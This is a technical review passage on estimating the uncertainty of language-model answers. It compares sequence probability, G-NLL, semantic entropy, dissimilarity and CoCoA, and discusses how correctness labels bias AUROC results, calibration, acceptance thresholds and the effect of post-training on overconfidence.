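Random samples of short answers often repeat each other. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions with Gemma 3 4B. Among answers of two to four tokens, about 30% to 50% were duplicates. A duplicate takes as much computation to generate as a new answer but adds no alternative.

Fadeeva and colleagues therefore replace the samples with the results of beam search, which are all distinct. Simply averaging over them would give improbable answers too much influence, so each answer bᵢ gets a weight equal to its share of the beams' total probability:

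wᵢ = p(bᵢ | x) / Σⱼ p(bⱼ | x)

The estimated dissimilarity is Σ wᵢ [1 − s(bᵢ, y\*)]. In the Canberra example, the three beams are "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "The answer is Sydney", with a total probability of 0.86. The estimate for the greedy answer is 0.20 / 0.86, or about 0.23, compared with the true value of 0.30. An estimate from three random samples would typically be off by 0.26.

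The same weights can be used in other measures. CoCoA multiplies the NLL by the new estimate, and semantic entropy adds up the weights within each group. At least two beams are necessary because, with only one beam, the greedy answer would be compared only with itself.

Beam search ignores every answer outside the beams, which biases the estimate. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that it is still more accurate than M random samples if

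(1 − m) × δ < σ / √M

Here m is the total probability of the M beams, and δ is the difference in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside them. The left side is the error from ignoring answers outside the beams. On the right, σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity over all answers, and dividing it by √M gives the typical error of random sampling.

From this, Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that beam search is always more accurate if m exceeds 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 0.842 for ten beams. In their TriviaQA test, 22.7% of questions met this condition. The share fell from about 41% for the shortest answers to about 2% for the longest. In the table above, the Cyprus question meets the condition (m = 0.860), but the Beethoven question does not (m = 0.777).

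This threshold is too low to guarantee the result, because the proof uses the largest possible value of σ when a guarantee needs the smallest. Suppose ten beams hold 0.85 of the probability, all of them agree with the returned answer, and every other answer disagrees. The true dissimilarity is 0.15 but the beam estimate is 0, so the error is 0.15. Ten random samples would typically be off by only 0.11. The original inequality gives a safe threshold of M/(M + 1), or about 0.909 for ten beams. At most 22.7% of the questions can have met it.

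Beam search can also be more accurate below either threshold if the answers outside the beams are about as dissimilar as those inside. In tests, it ranked answers better than random sampling mainly when the answers were short, and the advantage almost disappeared at about seven tokens. When answers are longer, random sampling produces fewer duplicates, and ten beams cover less of the probability.

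Better alternatives do not help if the similarity model scores their similarity wrongly. For the Beethoven question, the wordings of "six" account for 0.610 of the 0.777 probability covered by the beams. If the similarity model had rated them all as identical to "6", the dissimilarity would have been at most 0.22. The published value is 0.561, so the model must have rated some of them as quite different from "6". The score therefore still counts some variation in wording as doubt about the answer.

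### The cost of each measure

The table assumes ten alternatives and counts them separately from the answer the user sees.

| Measure | Answers generated | Extra model | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1 | None | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | 1 + 10 | Entailment | Yes, except the discrete version |
| Maximum cluster probability | 1 + 10 | Entailment | No, if estimated by counting |
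| Dissimilarity | 1 + 10 | Similarity | No |
| CoCoA | 1 + 10 | Similarity | Yes |
| Dissimilarity or CoCoA with beam search | 1 + 10 beams | Similarity | Yes |

Generating the answers usually takes the most compute. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens per response, ten more responses add 50,000 tokens. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may require too much computation for systems that must respond quickly.

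Comparing the answers usually takes much less computation than generating them. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions. It takes fewer if many answers match, because a new answer needs comparing with only one member of each group. Dissimilarity takes ten comparisons. DeBERTa-large has 1.5 billion parameters, and Kuhn and colleagues report that it compares a pair faster than their main model generates one token. Using a larger model such as GPT-3.5 for the comparisons takes more computation. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids entailment checks but still samples several answers. It groups them by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

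Beam search adds almost no computation if the program already uses it to choose the answer. A program that uses greedy decoding has to run beam search as well, though it may need fewer than ten beams. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, the benefit levelled off at about five beams on TriviaQA and at two on multiple-choice questions.

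## How well does sequence probability separate right answers from wrong ones?

Sequence probability separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well when the answers are short, but it often does little better than guessing when they are full sentences. Aichberger and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.721 for G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, slightly higher than that of the best rival, which needs ten sampled answers. Fadeeva and colleagues compared sequence probability with a different set of rivals and found that several clearly did better. Both results depend on how the researchers judged which answers were right, and some common ways of judging favour any score that penalises long answers.

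### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues took their questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), NQ-Open (questions from Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary mathematics problems). They tested six models, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. Each model answered every question once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence.

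The experiments compared G-NLL with predictive entropy, semantic entropy, length-normalised versions of both, and discrete semantic entropy, which only counts how many samples share a meaning. These other measures each used ten random samples per question, drawn at whichever of three temperatures had worked best on separate questions. G-NLL used one greedy answer per question and had no settings to tune.

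A test like this needs a correctness function, a rule or model that labels each answer right or wrong. The first of the two that Aichberger and colleagues used counts a short answer as right if its F1 score, a measure of the words it shares with the reference answer, is above 0.5. This rule does not suit full sentences, so they also had Llama 3.1 70B judge both the short answers and the sentences against the reference. This gave three settings for each of the six models, and G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18. The table shows averages over the models for G-NLL and its two strongest alternatives.

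| Answers | Labelled by | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy | Length-normalised semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| Short | LLM judge | 0.720 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| Full sentence | LLM judge | 0.617 | 0.606 | 0.591 |
| All 18 settings | | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.703 |

The first two rows differ only in how answers are labeled correct or incorrect. Replacing word overlap with a judge lowers G-NLL's AUROC by more than 0.1 and roughly halves its lead. The choice of correctness function therefore affects the result much more than the choice among these three measures.

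All the measures are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the answers are sentences. G-NLL's average AUROC for sentences was 0.67 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on NQ-Open, the latter close to guessing. Sentences can be worded in more ways, which adds to the NLL.

Another measure scored higher than G-NLL in five settings, including all three for the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. On that model's sentences, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.562, compared with 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy. On its short answers, G-NLL scored 0.792 with word overlap and 0.699 with the judge, compared with 0.799 and 0.709 for length-normalised semantic entropy. The other two settings were sentences from the two Falcon Mamba models.

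G-NLL's average lead over discrete semantic entropy comes mostly from the pretrained models. G-NLL averaged 0.730 against 0.708 over the nine settings with pretrained models, and 0.711 against 0.707 over the nine with instruction-tuned models. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the smaller lead is more relevant to them.

Differences of this size have little effect on the quality of the accepted answers. When Aichberger and colleagues withheld the least certain fifth of the answers, average accuracy on the rest was 72.9% with G-NLL and 72.0% with length-normalised predictive entropy, the best rival on this measure. The stronger argument for G-NLL is that it does about as well as these rivals without generating ten more answers.

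Dividing G-NLL by the number of tokens lowered the AUROC in all 18 settings. For sentences from the pretrained 70B model, it fell from 0.649 to 0.529. Aichberger and colleagues attribute the drop to averaging, which dilutes the effect of the few improbable tokens.

### Does a more probable answer give a better score?

The argument from the zero-one score supports using the probability of the mode, so the uncertainty measure should improve as the answer it is computed from gets closer to the mode. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA. They produced one answer to each question by random sampling at several temperatures, by greedy decoding and by beam search, and used the NLL of that answer to measure uncertainty. The NLL worked significantly better with greedy decoding than with sampling, and slightly better with beam search than with greedy decoding.

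That test apparently changed only the score and kept the same answers labelled right or wrong. The result is different when beam search also chooses the answer that the user sees. Aichberger and colleagues repeated their main experiment with answers from a beam search with five beams. The table compares the AUROC of the answer's NLL in the two experiments.

| Answers | Labelled by | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
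|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Word overlap | 0.826 | 0.832 |
| Short | LLM judge | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| Full sentence | LLM judge | 0.617 | 0.572 |
| All 18 settings | | 0.721 | 0.709 |

Beam search helped very little on short answers and clearly hurt results on sentences. Fadeeva and colleagues found a larger loss, even though their answers were short. When they scored the top beam search answer instead of the greedy answer, the PRR of sequence probability fell for five of their six models. It fell from 0.344 to 0.174 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.289 to 0.090 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 3 8B.

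Fadeeva and colleagues also describe an earlier study with a similar finding, *Decoding Uncertainty* by Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025). It examined how the decoding method affects sequence probability and mean token entropy, two scores based on token probabilities. The scores sometimes worked worse with beam search than with greedy decoding or contrastive search, which avoids tokens that are too similar to the preceding text. The study did not include random sampling.

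One possible reason is that beam search selects answers for their high probability. If it replaces a low-probability wrong answer from greedy decoding with a more probable wrong answer, the uncertainty score falls even though the answer is still wrong. None of these studies tested this explanation. A developer who switches from greedy decoding to beam search should test the uncertainty score again, even if the answers improve.

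### Rivals that compare the samples with the answer

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B on six question sets. TriviaQA and Web Questions test what a model remembers, CoQA and HotpotQA supply a text that contains the answer, and CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests. AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether a text agrees with a reference, graded the answers.

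The next table gives the PRR of the main measures, averaged over the six question sets. Every measure that needs alternatives used ten of them.

| Measure | Llama base | Llama instruct | Gemma base | Gemma instruct | Qwen base | Qwen instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.410 | 0.344 | 0.471 | 0.292 | 0.376 | 0.289 |
| Perplexity | 0.452 | 0.323 | 0.525 | 0.288 | 0.372 | 0.276 |
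| Mean token entropy | 0.422 | 0.364 | 0.476 | 0.317 | 0.407 | 0.297 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.414 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.299 |
| Dissimilarity, random samples | 0.505 | 0.379 | 0.630 | 0.206 | 0.477 | 0.327 |
| Dissimilarity, beam search | 0.543 | 0.417 | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.478 | 0.355 |
| CoCoA, beam search | 0.521 | 0.426 | 0.615 | 0.345 | 0.473 | 0.347 |

Dissimilarity, which measures how much the model's other answers differ from the returned one, did better than sequence probability for five of the six models. CoCoA, which multiplies dissimilarity by the NLL, did better than sequence probability for all six. With beam search, CoCoA's PRR averaged 0.45 over the six models, compared with 0.36 for sequence probability.

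The instruction-tuned Gemma model was the exception, and its results depended on the kind of question. On TriviaQA, dissimilarity with random samples scored 0.549 and sequence probability scored 0.442. On CommonsenseQA, dissimilarity scored 0.024, close to random order, while sequence probability scored 0.254. This may be because ten samples of a multiple-choice answer are often identical, which leaves only the exact probability to distinguish the questions.

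Mean token entropy also needs only one answer, and it did slightly better than sequence probability for all six models. The largest difference was 0.031.

Perplexity scored higher than sequence probability for the base versions of Llama and Gemma and slightly lower for the other four models. Most of its lead comes from HotpotQA, where its PRR with the Gemma base model was 0.527, compared with 0.274 for sequence probability. Without HotpotQA, perplexity's average lead shrinks from 0.054 to 0.014 for the Gemma base model and from 0.042 to 0.017 for the Llama base model. HotpotQA was the only question set whose prompts contained no example answers, so the base models may have written answers of very uneven length, which would lower the PRR of sequence probability more than that of perplexity.

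### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they compared sequence probability with different methods. Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL only with forms of entropy, not with dissimilarity or CoCoA. Both studies included semantic entropy, and their results for that comparison roughly agree. Averaged over the six models that Fadeeva and colleagues tested, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.364 and semantic entropy had 0.350.

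They also agree that sequence probability's advantage depends on the kind of model. For the three base models in the table above, sequence probability averaged 0.419 and semantic entropy 0.378. For the three instruction-tuned models, semantic entropy averaged slightly higher, 0.323 against 0.308. Aichberger and colleagues likewise found that G-NLL had a clear lead with pretrained models and almost none with instruction-tuned ones.

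The studies also report different metrics, so the 0.721 in one can't be compared directly with the 0.471 in the other. Fadeeva and colleagues report both AUROC and PRR for the Gemma base model. The average AUROC was 0.736 for semantic entropy, 0.763 for sequence probability, 0.788 for perplexity and 0.836 for dissimilarity with random samples. The four measures rank in the same order by PRR. The choice of metric therefore changes how large the differences look, but it doesn't explain why sequence probability came first in one study and not in the other.

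The choice of correctness function may explain more. Aichberger and colleagues used word overlap and a large judge model, while Fadeeva and colleagues used AlignScore. AlignScore was trained partly to judge whether one text follows from another, and dissimilarity relies on a model trained for the same task. The score and the labels could therefore share some mistakes, which would make dissimilarity look better than it is. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a similarity model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. With the Gemma base model, this lowered the PRR of dissimilarity with random samples from 0.630 to 0.567, still well above the 0.471 of sequence probability. This result reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because AlignScore's training also covered similarity of meaning.

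### When the score and the labels both favour short answers

Word overlap can mark a right answer as wrong just because it is long. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It divides the length of this series by the number of words in the answer (precision) and by the number in the reference (recall). The F1 score combines the two:

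F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" has a precision and recall of 1, so its F1 is 1. "The capital is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/4, so its F1 is 0.4. With the usual threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong, just like "The answer is Sydney", which has an F1 of 0.

The NLL also tends to be higher for longer answers. If the correctness function wrongly rejects long answers, the NLL can appear to detect errors that the model never made.

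The effect can be large. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers, all with a low NLL, and 100 long ones, all with a high NLL, and 70 of each are right. The NLL doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the correctness function labels all the short answers correctly but rejects half of the 70 right long ones. It then labels 70 short and 35 long answers as right, and 30 short and 65 long answers as wrong. With these labels, the AUROC of the NLL is about 0.68.

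In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty measures with seven correctness functions, using four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Some correctness functions count the words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer, some compare numerical representations of the two, and some use a language model as a judge. The ranking of the eight measures changed with the correctness function. Sequence probability, perplexity and classifiers trained on the model's internal state changed rank the most.

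To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected human judgments of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Four people judged only whether each answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge of the subject.

Two language-model judges, AlignScore and Qwen2.5-72B with written instructions, agreed best with the human judges. The next best was ROUGE-L recall, which counts an answer as right only if it contains all the words of the reference in order. Recall does not penalise extra words, but this also means a model can be marked right for listing several answers, one of which is right. The results for ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on the threshold. A badly chosen one gave nearly all answers the same label, and agreement with the human judges disappeared.

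Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length alone as an uncertainty measure. It was competitive with the other measures when answers were labeled right or wrong by word overlap or by comparing numerical representations, but it ranked last when language models judged the answers. So long answers to these questions were not much more likely to be wrong, and length appeared to work mostly because of how the answers were labeled.

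This casts doubt on some earlier evidence for sequence probability. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the shared preference for short answers may have inflated its rank in *LM-Polygraph*. The same preference may also explain part of G-NLL's lead in the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, which was larger when word overlap was used to score the answers than when the judge scored them. It can't explain the whole lead, because G-NLL was still ahead by about 0.01 with the judge.

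Properties other than length can also affect both the score and the labels. For example, a right answer that uses rare words may have a low probability and also share few words with the reference. Language-model judges can cause similar problems if the same model is also used in calculating the uncertainty. In the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B judged answers from its own model family, so the judge and the tested model may sometimes have made the same mistake. If a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer and the judge accepts it, the NLL looks more reliable than it is.

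### What random mistakes in the labels do

Mistakes that have nothing to do with the uncertainty score are less harmful. They pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but, with enough questions, leave the measures in the same order. Santilli and colleagues derive a formula for this case, which simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. With perfect labels, a and b are both 1, and the measured value equals the true value.

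Ielanskyi and three co-authors, who include all three authors of the G-NLL paper, give a simpler version in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. If the correctness function flips each label with probability p, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If a measure has a true AUROC of 0.80 and 10% of the labels are flipped, its observed AUROC is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74. A second measure with a true AUROC of 0.76 would have an observed AUROC of about 0.71, so the order is still right but the gap shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.03.

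The simpler formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Labelling errors lower the measured AUROC more when one group is much larger. Suppose 80% of 1,000 answers are right and 10% of the labels in each group are flipped. Then 80 right answers are labelled wrong, and 20 wrong answers are labelled right. Only 180 of the 260 answers labelled wrong really are wrong, so b is 0.69, while a is 0.97. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as about 0.70. The more accurate a model is, the more the measured AUROC depends on whether the few answers labelled wrong really are wrong.

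A language-model judge adds randomness to the AUROC, because its verdicts can change with the wording of the instructions, the choice of judge or a second try. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated how much such choices affect the AUROC on one dataset with one model. With a single judge, the standard deviation reached 0.04, which corresponds to a 95% range of about 0.08 in either direction. Using four different judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. They therefore recommend computing the AUROC separately with several judges and averaging the results. This is cheap because a judge writes only a few tokens per answer, and all the judging for their study cost about $40.

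G-NLL's average lead over discrete semantic entropy was 0.014, which is small compared with this uncertainty. Averaging over many settings removes some of the noise, and Aichberger and colleagues report standard errors of only 0.003 for their averages. But they used the same judge throughout, so averaging would not remove any systematic errors it made.

### Choosing the labels to suit the measure

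Researchers can make almost any measure look better by choosing the correctness function. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed this with 14 measures on question-answering datasets. For each measure, they counted how often it ranked among the top three, first with labels from several judges and then with the correctness function that suited that measure best. Random ranking would put each measure in the top three 21% of the time.

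| Measure | Top-three rate, average over judges | Top-three rate, most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.438 | 0.556 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |

Averaged over judges, G-NLL ranks third in this table, behind length-normalised semantic entropy and SentenceSAR, which lowers the predictive entropy when samples resemble each other. With labels chosen in its favour, G-NLL has the highest rate. Choosing the labels raises the rate for answer length almost as much, which fits the finding that some correctness functions penalise long answers.

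Even with several judges, answer length reached the top three nearly as often as G-NLL. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last with language-model judges. The two studies used different datasets, models and ways of producing answers, so length may really have predicted errors in one and not in the other. Either way, a test of G-NLL should include length as a baseline.

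Some of the disagreement between correctness functions comes from how they are implemented. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words. In a widely used implementation, ROUGE-2 returns zero if either text has fewer than two words, and BLEU returns zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so a perfect answer can score zero.

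The two critical studies also disagree about AlignScore. Santilli and colleagues found that it agreed well with human judgments and did not depend on answer length. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked the uncertainty measures differently from every other correctness function they tried, but they used a small version of AlignScore with default settings and say that adjustments might bring it closer to the others. This disagreement matters for the results of Fadeeva and colleagues, which all rest on AlignScore.

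### Code and other tasks

Ielanskyi and colleagues used two tasks that don't need a judge, because a program can check the answers exactly. In BigCodeBench, a model completes Python programs, and a solution counts as right only if it passes all its tests. In COLLIE, a model writes text that must satisfy precise rules. A language-model judge is a poor substitute for these exact checks. On COLLIE, a correct text can differ completely from the reference, and only the largest judges, with specially adapted instructions, ranked the uncertainty measures similarly to the exact checks.

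They also ran two tests that need no labels for individual answers. In the first, they measured whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no answer. In the second, they shuffled some of the words in a story and measured whether uncertainty about a question on the story rises with the share of words moved.

To combine all these results, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Every measure starts with 1,000 points. A program repeatedly picks one combination of dataset and model and two measures, and the measure with the higher AUROC wins points from the other. A measure that leads by d points should win with probability

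1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 400 points to 91%. The rating can combine measures tested on different sets of tasks, but it ignores the size of each win. A measure that wins nine comparisons by 0.001 and loses the tenth by 0.2 gets a high rating, although its average AUROC is lower.

No measure did best on every task. Only G-NLL and EigenScore did well on code, which needs longer outputs than trivia questions. EigenScore samples several answers and measures how widely the model's internal representations of them are spread. G-NLL is much easier to use for code because it doesn't need extra samples or access to the model's internal state. Simple measures were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering.

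Normalising for length and giving more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning both hurt performance in nearly all settings. The exception was the shuffled stories, where normalising helped both perplexity and semantic entropy, and answer length alone was a very strong signal. Ielanskyi and colleagues do not explain why.

All the measures did poorly with pretrained models, and a baseline of random scores got a relatively high rating. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for pretrained models separately. Aichberger and colleagues found that G-NLL had its clearest lead with pretrained models, but only on question answering.

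## When can sequence probability decide whether to accept an answer?

A program can use a sequence probability threshold to accept or withhold answers if someone has first tested the threshold on labelled answers from the same model to the same kind of question. The raw probability rarely equals the chance that the answer is right. In the Canberra example, the greedy answer has a probability of 0.30, although the model gives 0.70 to Canberra. Some wrong answers have probabilities too high for any useful threshold to exclude.

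### Ranking and calibration

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every sequence probability would leave both unchanged. If the score is also meant to give the chance that an answer is right, it must be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

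ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose half of a model's answers have a probability of 0.2 and are right 60% of the time, while the other half have a probability of 0.4 and are right 90% of the time. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is very high, but the answers with the higher probability are still right more often. Replacing 0.2 with 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.9 reduces the ECE to zero. Giving every answer a score of 0.75 would also produce an ECE of zero, because 75% of the answers are right, but the scores couldn't be used to rank the answers.

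### Rank-calibration

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, call a score rank-calibrated if answers with lower uncertainty are better on average. This definition applies to the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which has no upper limit and so can't be read as a probability.

If answers are simply right or wrong, a rank-calibrated score u can be turned into a calibrated one by a single decreasing function:

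g(u) = share of right answers among those with score u

Estimating g takes labelled answers. The function applies only to the kind of questions and the model that produced them.

The rank-calibration error measures how far a score is from this ideal. Suppose five equal bins, from the lowest NLL to the highest, have accuracies of 0.95, 0.80, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. Each bin's gap is the absolute difference between the share of other bins with a lower NLL and the share with at least the same accuracy. For the second bin, one of the four other bins has a lower NLL and two have at least the same accuracy, so the gap is 0.25. The third bin also has a gap of 0.25, and the rest have none. The error is the average gap, 0.10. Huang and colleagues prove that a score can have any combination of this error and the ECE up to 0.5 each.

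The experiments used Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model and three sets of questions. The ranges below cover four automatic measures of answer quality and two sampling temperatures.

| Dataset | Rank-calibration error, NLL | Rank-calibration error, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.014 to 0.049 | 0.027 to 0.084 |
| SQuAD | 0.038 to 0.064 | 0.063 to 0.274 |
| NQ-Open | 0.097 to 0.212 | 0.055 to 0.074 |

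The NLL was close to rank-calibrated on TriviaQA but not on NQ-Open, so answers with a lower NLL may not be more accurate on a new dataset. These answers were sampled from a 2023 model, and greedy answers may behave differently. A low rank-calibration error also doesn't mean that the score separates right answers from wrong ones well, because accuracy may differ only slightly between bins.

### Setting a threshold

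Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions and gets 700 right. A program accepts the 600 answers with the lowest NLL, with these results:

| | Accepted | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| Wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The threshold blocks 80% of the errors and raises accuracy from 70% across all answers to 90% among the accepted ones. It also blocks 160 correct answers, which are 40% of the total blocked.

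Whether this is a good trade depends on the costs. Suppose a person can answer any withheld question correctly at a cost of 1, and each wrong answer that gets through costs 10. The 60 wrong answers and 400 withheld questions then cost 60 × 10 + 400 × 1 = 1,000 in total. Sending all 1,000 questions to the person would cost the same, so using the model saves nothing in this case.

The threshold is too loose because 90% is only an average. Suppose the 50 accepted answers closest to the threshold include 35 right and 15 wrong ones. Accepting them costs 150, while passing them on costs 50. Withholding them as well lowers the total cost to 900. In general, a program should accept an answer if

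p > 1 − r / c

where p is the chance that this particular answer is right, r is the cost of passing it on, and c is the cost of an accepted error. Here the limit is 0.9, and answers near the threshold have a p of only 0.7. Applying this rule takes a calibrated score. Ranking is enough if the limit is a budget instead, for example if staff can check 400 answers a day.

The accuracy above a threshold is also an estimate. If 540 out of 600 answers are right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 percentage points in either direction, compared with almost 8 points if 54 out of 60 are right.

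### Why a threshold does not carry over

A threshold can fail on a new task even if the score separates right from wrong answers just as well there. The threshold in the example accepts 77% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If both rates stay the same on a harder task, where the model gets only 400 of 1,000 questions right, the program accepts about 309 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers then falls from 90% to 72%. The AUROC could be identical on both tasks, so it would not show this drop.

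The same minimum sequence probability is much stricter for long answers than for short ones. A minimum of 0.5 requires an average token probability of 0.87 for a 5-token answer and 0.986 for a 50-token answer.

Changing the model can do more damage than either. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team that defined rank-calibration) gave about 22,000 factual questions to five models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used greedy decoding and a threshold of 0.95 on the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The error rates below are calculated from their counts.

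| Model | Base: accepted | Base: wrong among accepted | Instruct: accepted | Instruct: wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 3.9% | 25% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 2.6% | 31% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 2.6% | 25% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 8% | 3.2% | 24% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 3.7% | 40% | 23.5% |

A developer who set the threshold on base Mistral and then switched to the instruction-tuned version would go from one error in 25 accepted answers to one in four. The score would still help separate correct answers from wrong ones, since the instruction-tuned model is correct on 75% of answers above the threshold and 31% of those below it. But the developer would need to measure accuracy again and probably choose a stricter threshold.

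### Why post-training changes calibration

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because it minimises the logarithmic score. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability to 60% would reduce the training loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining makes such corrections whenever they are easy to learn. For a correction to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict from the question alone how its probability will be spread over possible answers.

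Researchers tested calibration at the level of meaning. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of their size or whether they replied in a word or a sentence.

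Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, and its loss is not a proper scoring rule.

Written reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, because the model can't predict its final answer before working it out. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on school mathematics. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy.

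These results concern the probability of a meaning. A calibrated model's sequence probability gives the chance that an answer is right only if the model puts nearly all of the meaning's probability on one wording. Short answers from a base model come closest to meeting this condition.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, pushes models towards certainty. The expected reward is the total probability the model gives to the right answers, so, as with the linear score, the model does best by putting all its probability on the answer most likely to be right.

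*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, became more overconfident during training. Its average confidence on AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its expected calibration error, counting only overconfident bins, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper defines confidence as the sequence probability, but a 1,000-token solution would need an average probability of 0.9999 per token to reach 0.88. The reported confidence is therefore probably either the probability of the final answer alone or an average over tokens.

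Ma and colleagues also prove that putting all probability on a single right solution is one of the best policies under this reward. They call it the best policy, but spreading the probability over several right solutions earns the same reward, so training doesn't require the policy to collapse onto one.

Part of the overconfidence comes from the chat format, not the model's weights. *The Alignment Paradox* counts wrong answers above the 0.95 threshold with and without this format.

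| Model | Base | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

The paper attributes most of the increase to the weights, but these counts don't support that for every model. Dropping the chat format removed 49% of the increase for Mistral, 85% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. Stock phrases in chat replies, which raise the average, may explain some of this. The paper's main comparison also gives quite different counts for some of these models, such as 1,768 instead of 924 for Qwen, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

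Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

Several new training methods try to limit the harm to calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* caps how far DPO can raise a preferred reply above a rejected one when the model is uncertain, which produced up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO. Ma and colleagues train the model to state its confidence after the solution and reward the two separately. This lowered Qwen3-8B's average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128, with the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, use the model's confidence in its reasoning to correct its confidence in the answer, and report better calibration on unfamiliar questions too.

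### Errors that no threshold catches

A stricter probability threshold improves accuracy only if wrong answers become rarer as probability rises. Suppose the 200 most probable answers in a test include 10 wrong ones, spread evenly. Accepting only the top 100 would still let through 5 wrong answers, so accuracy would stay at 95%.

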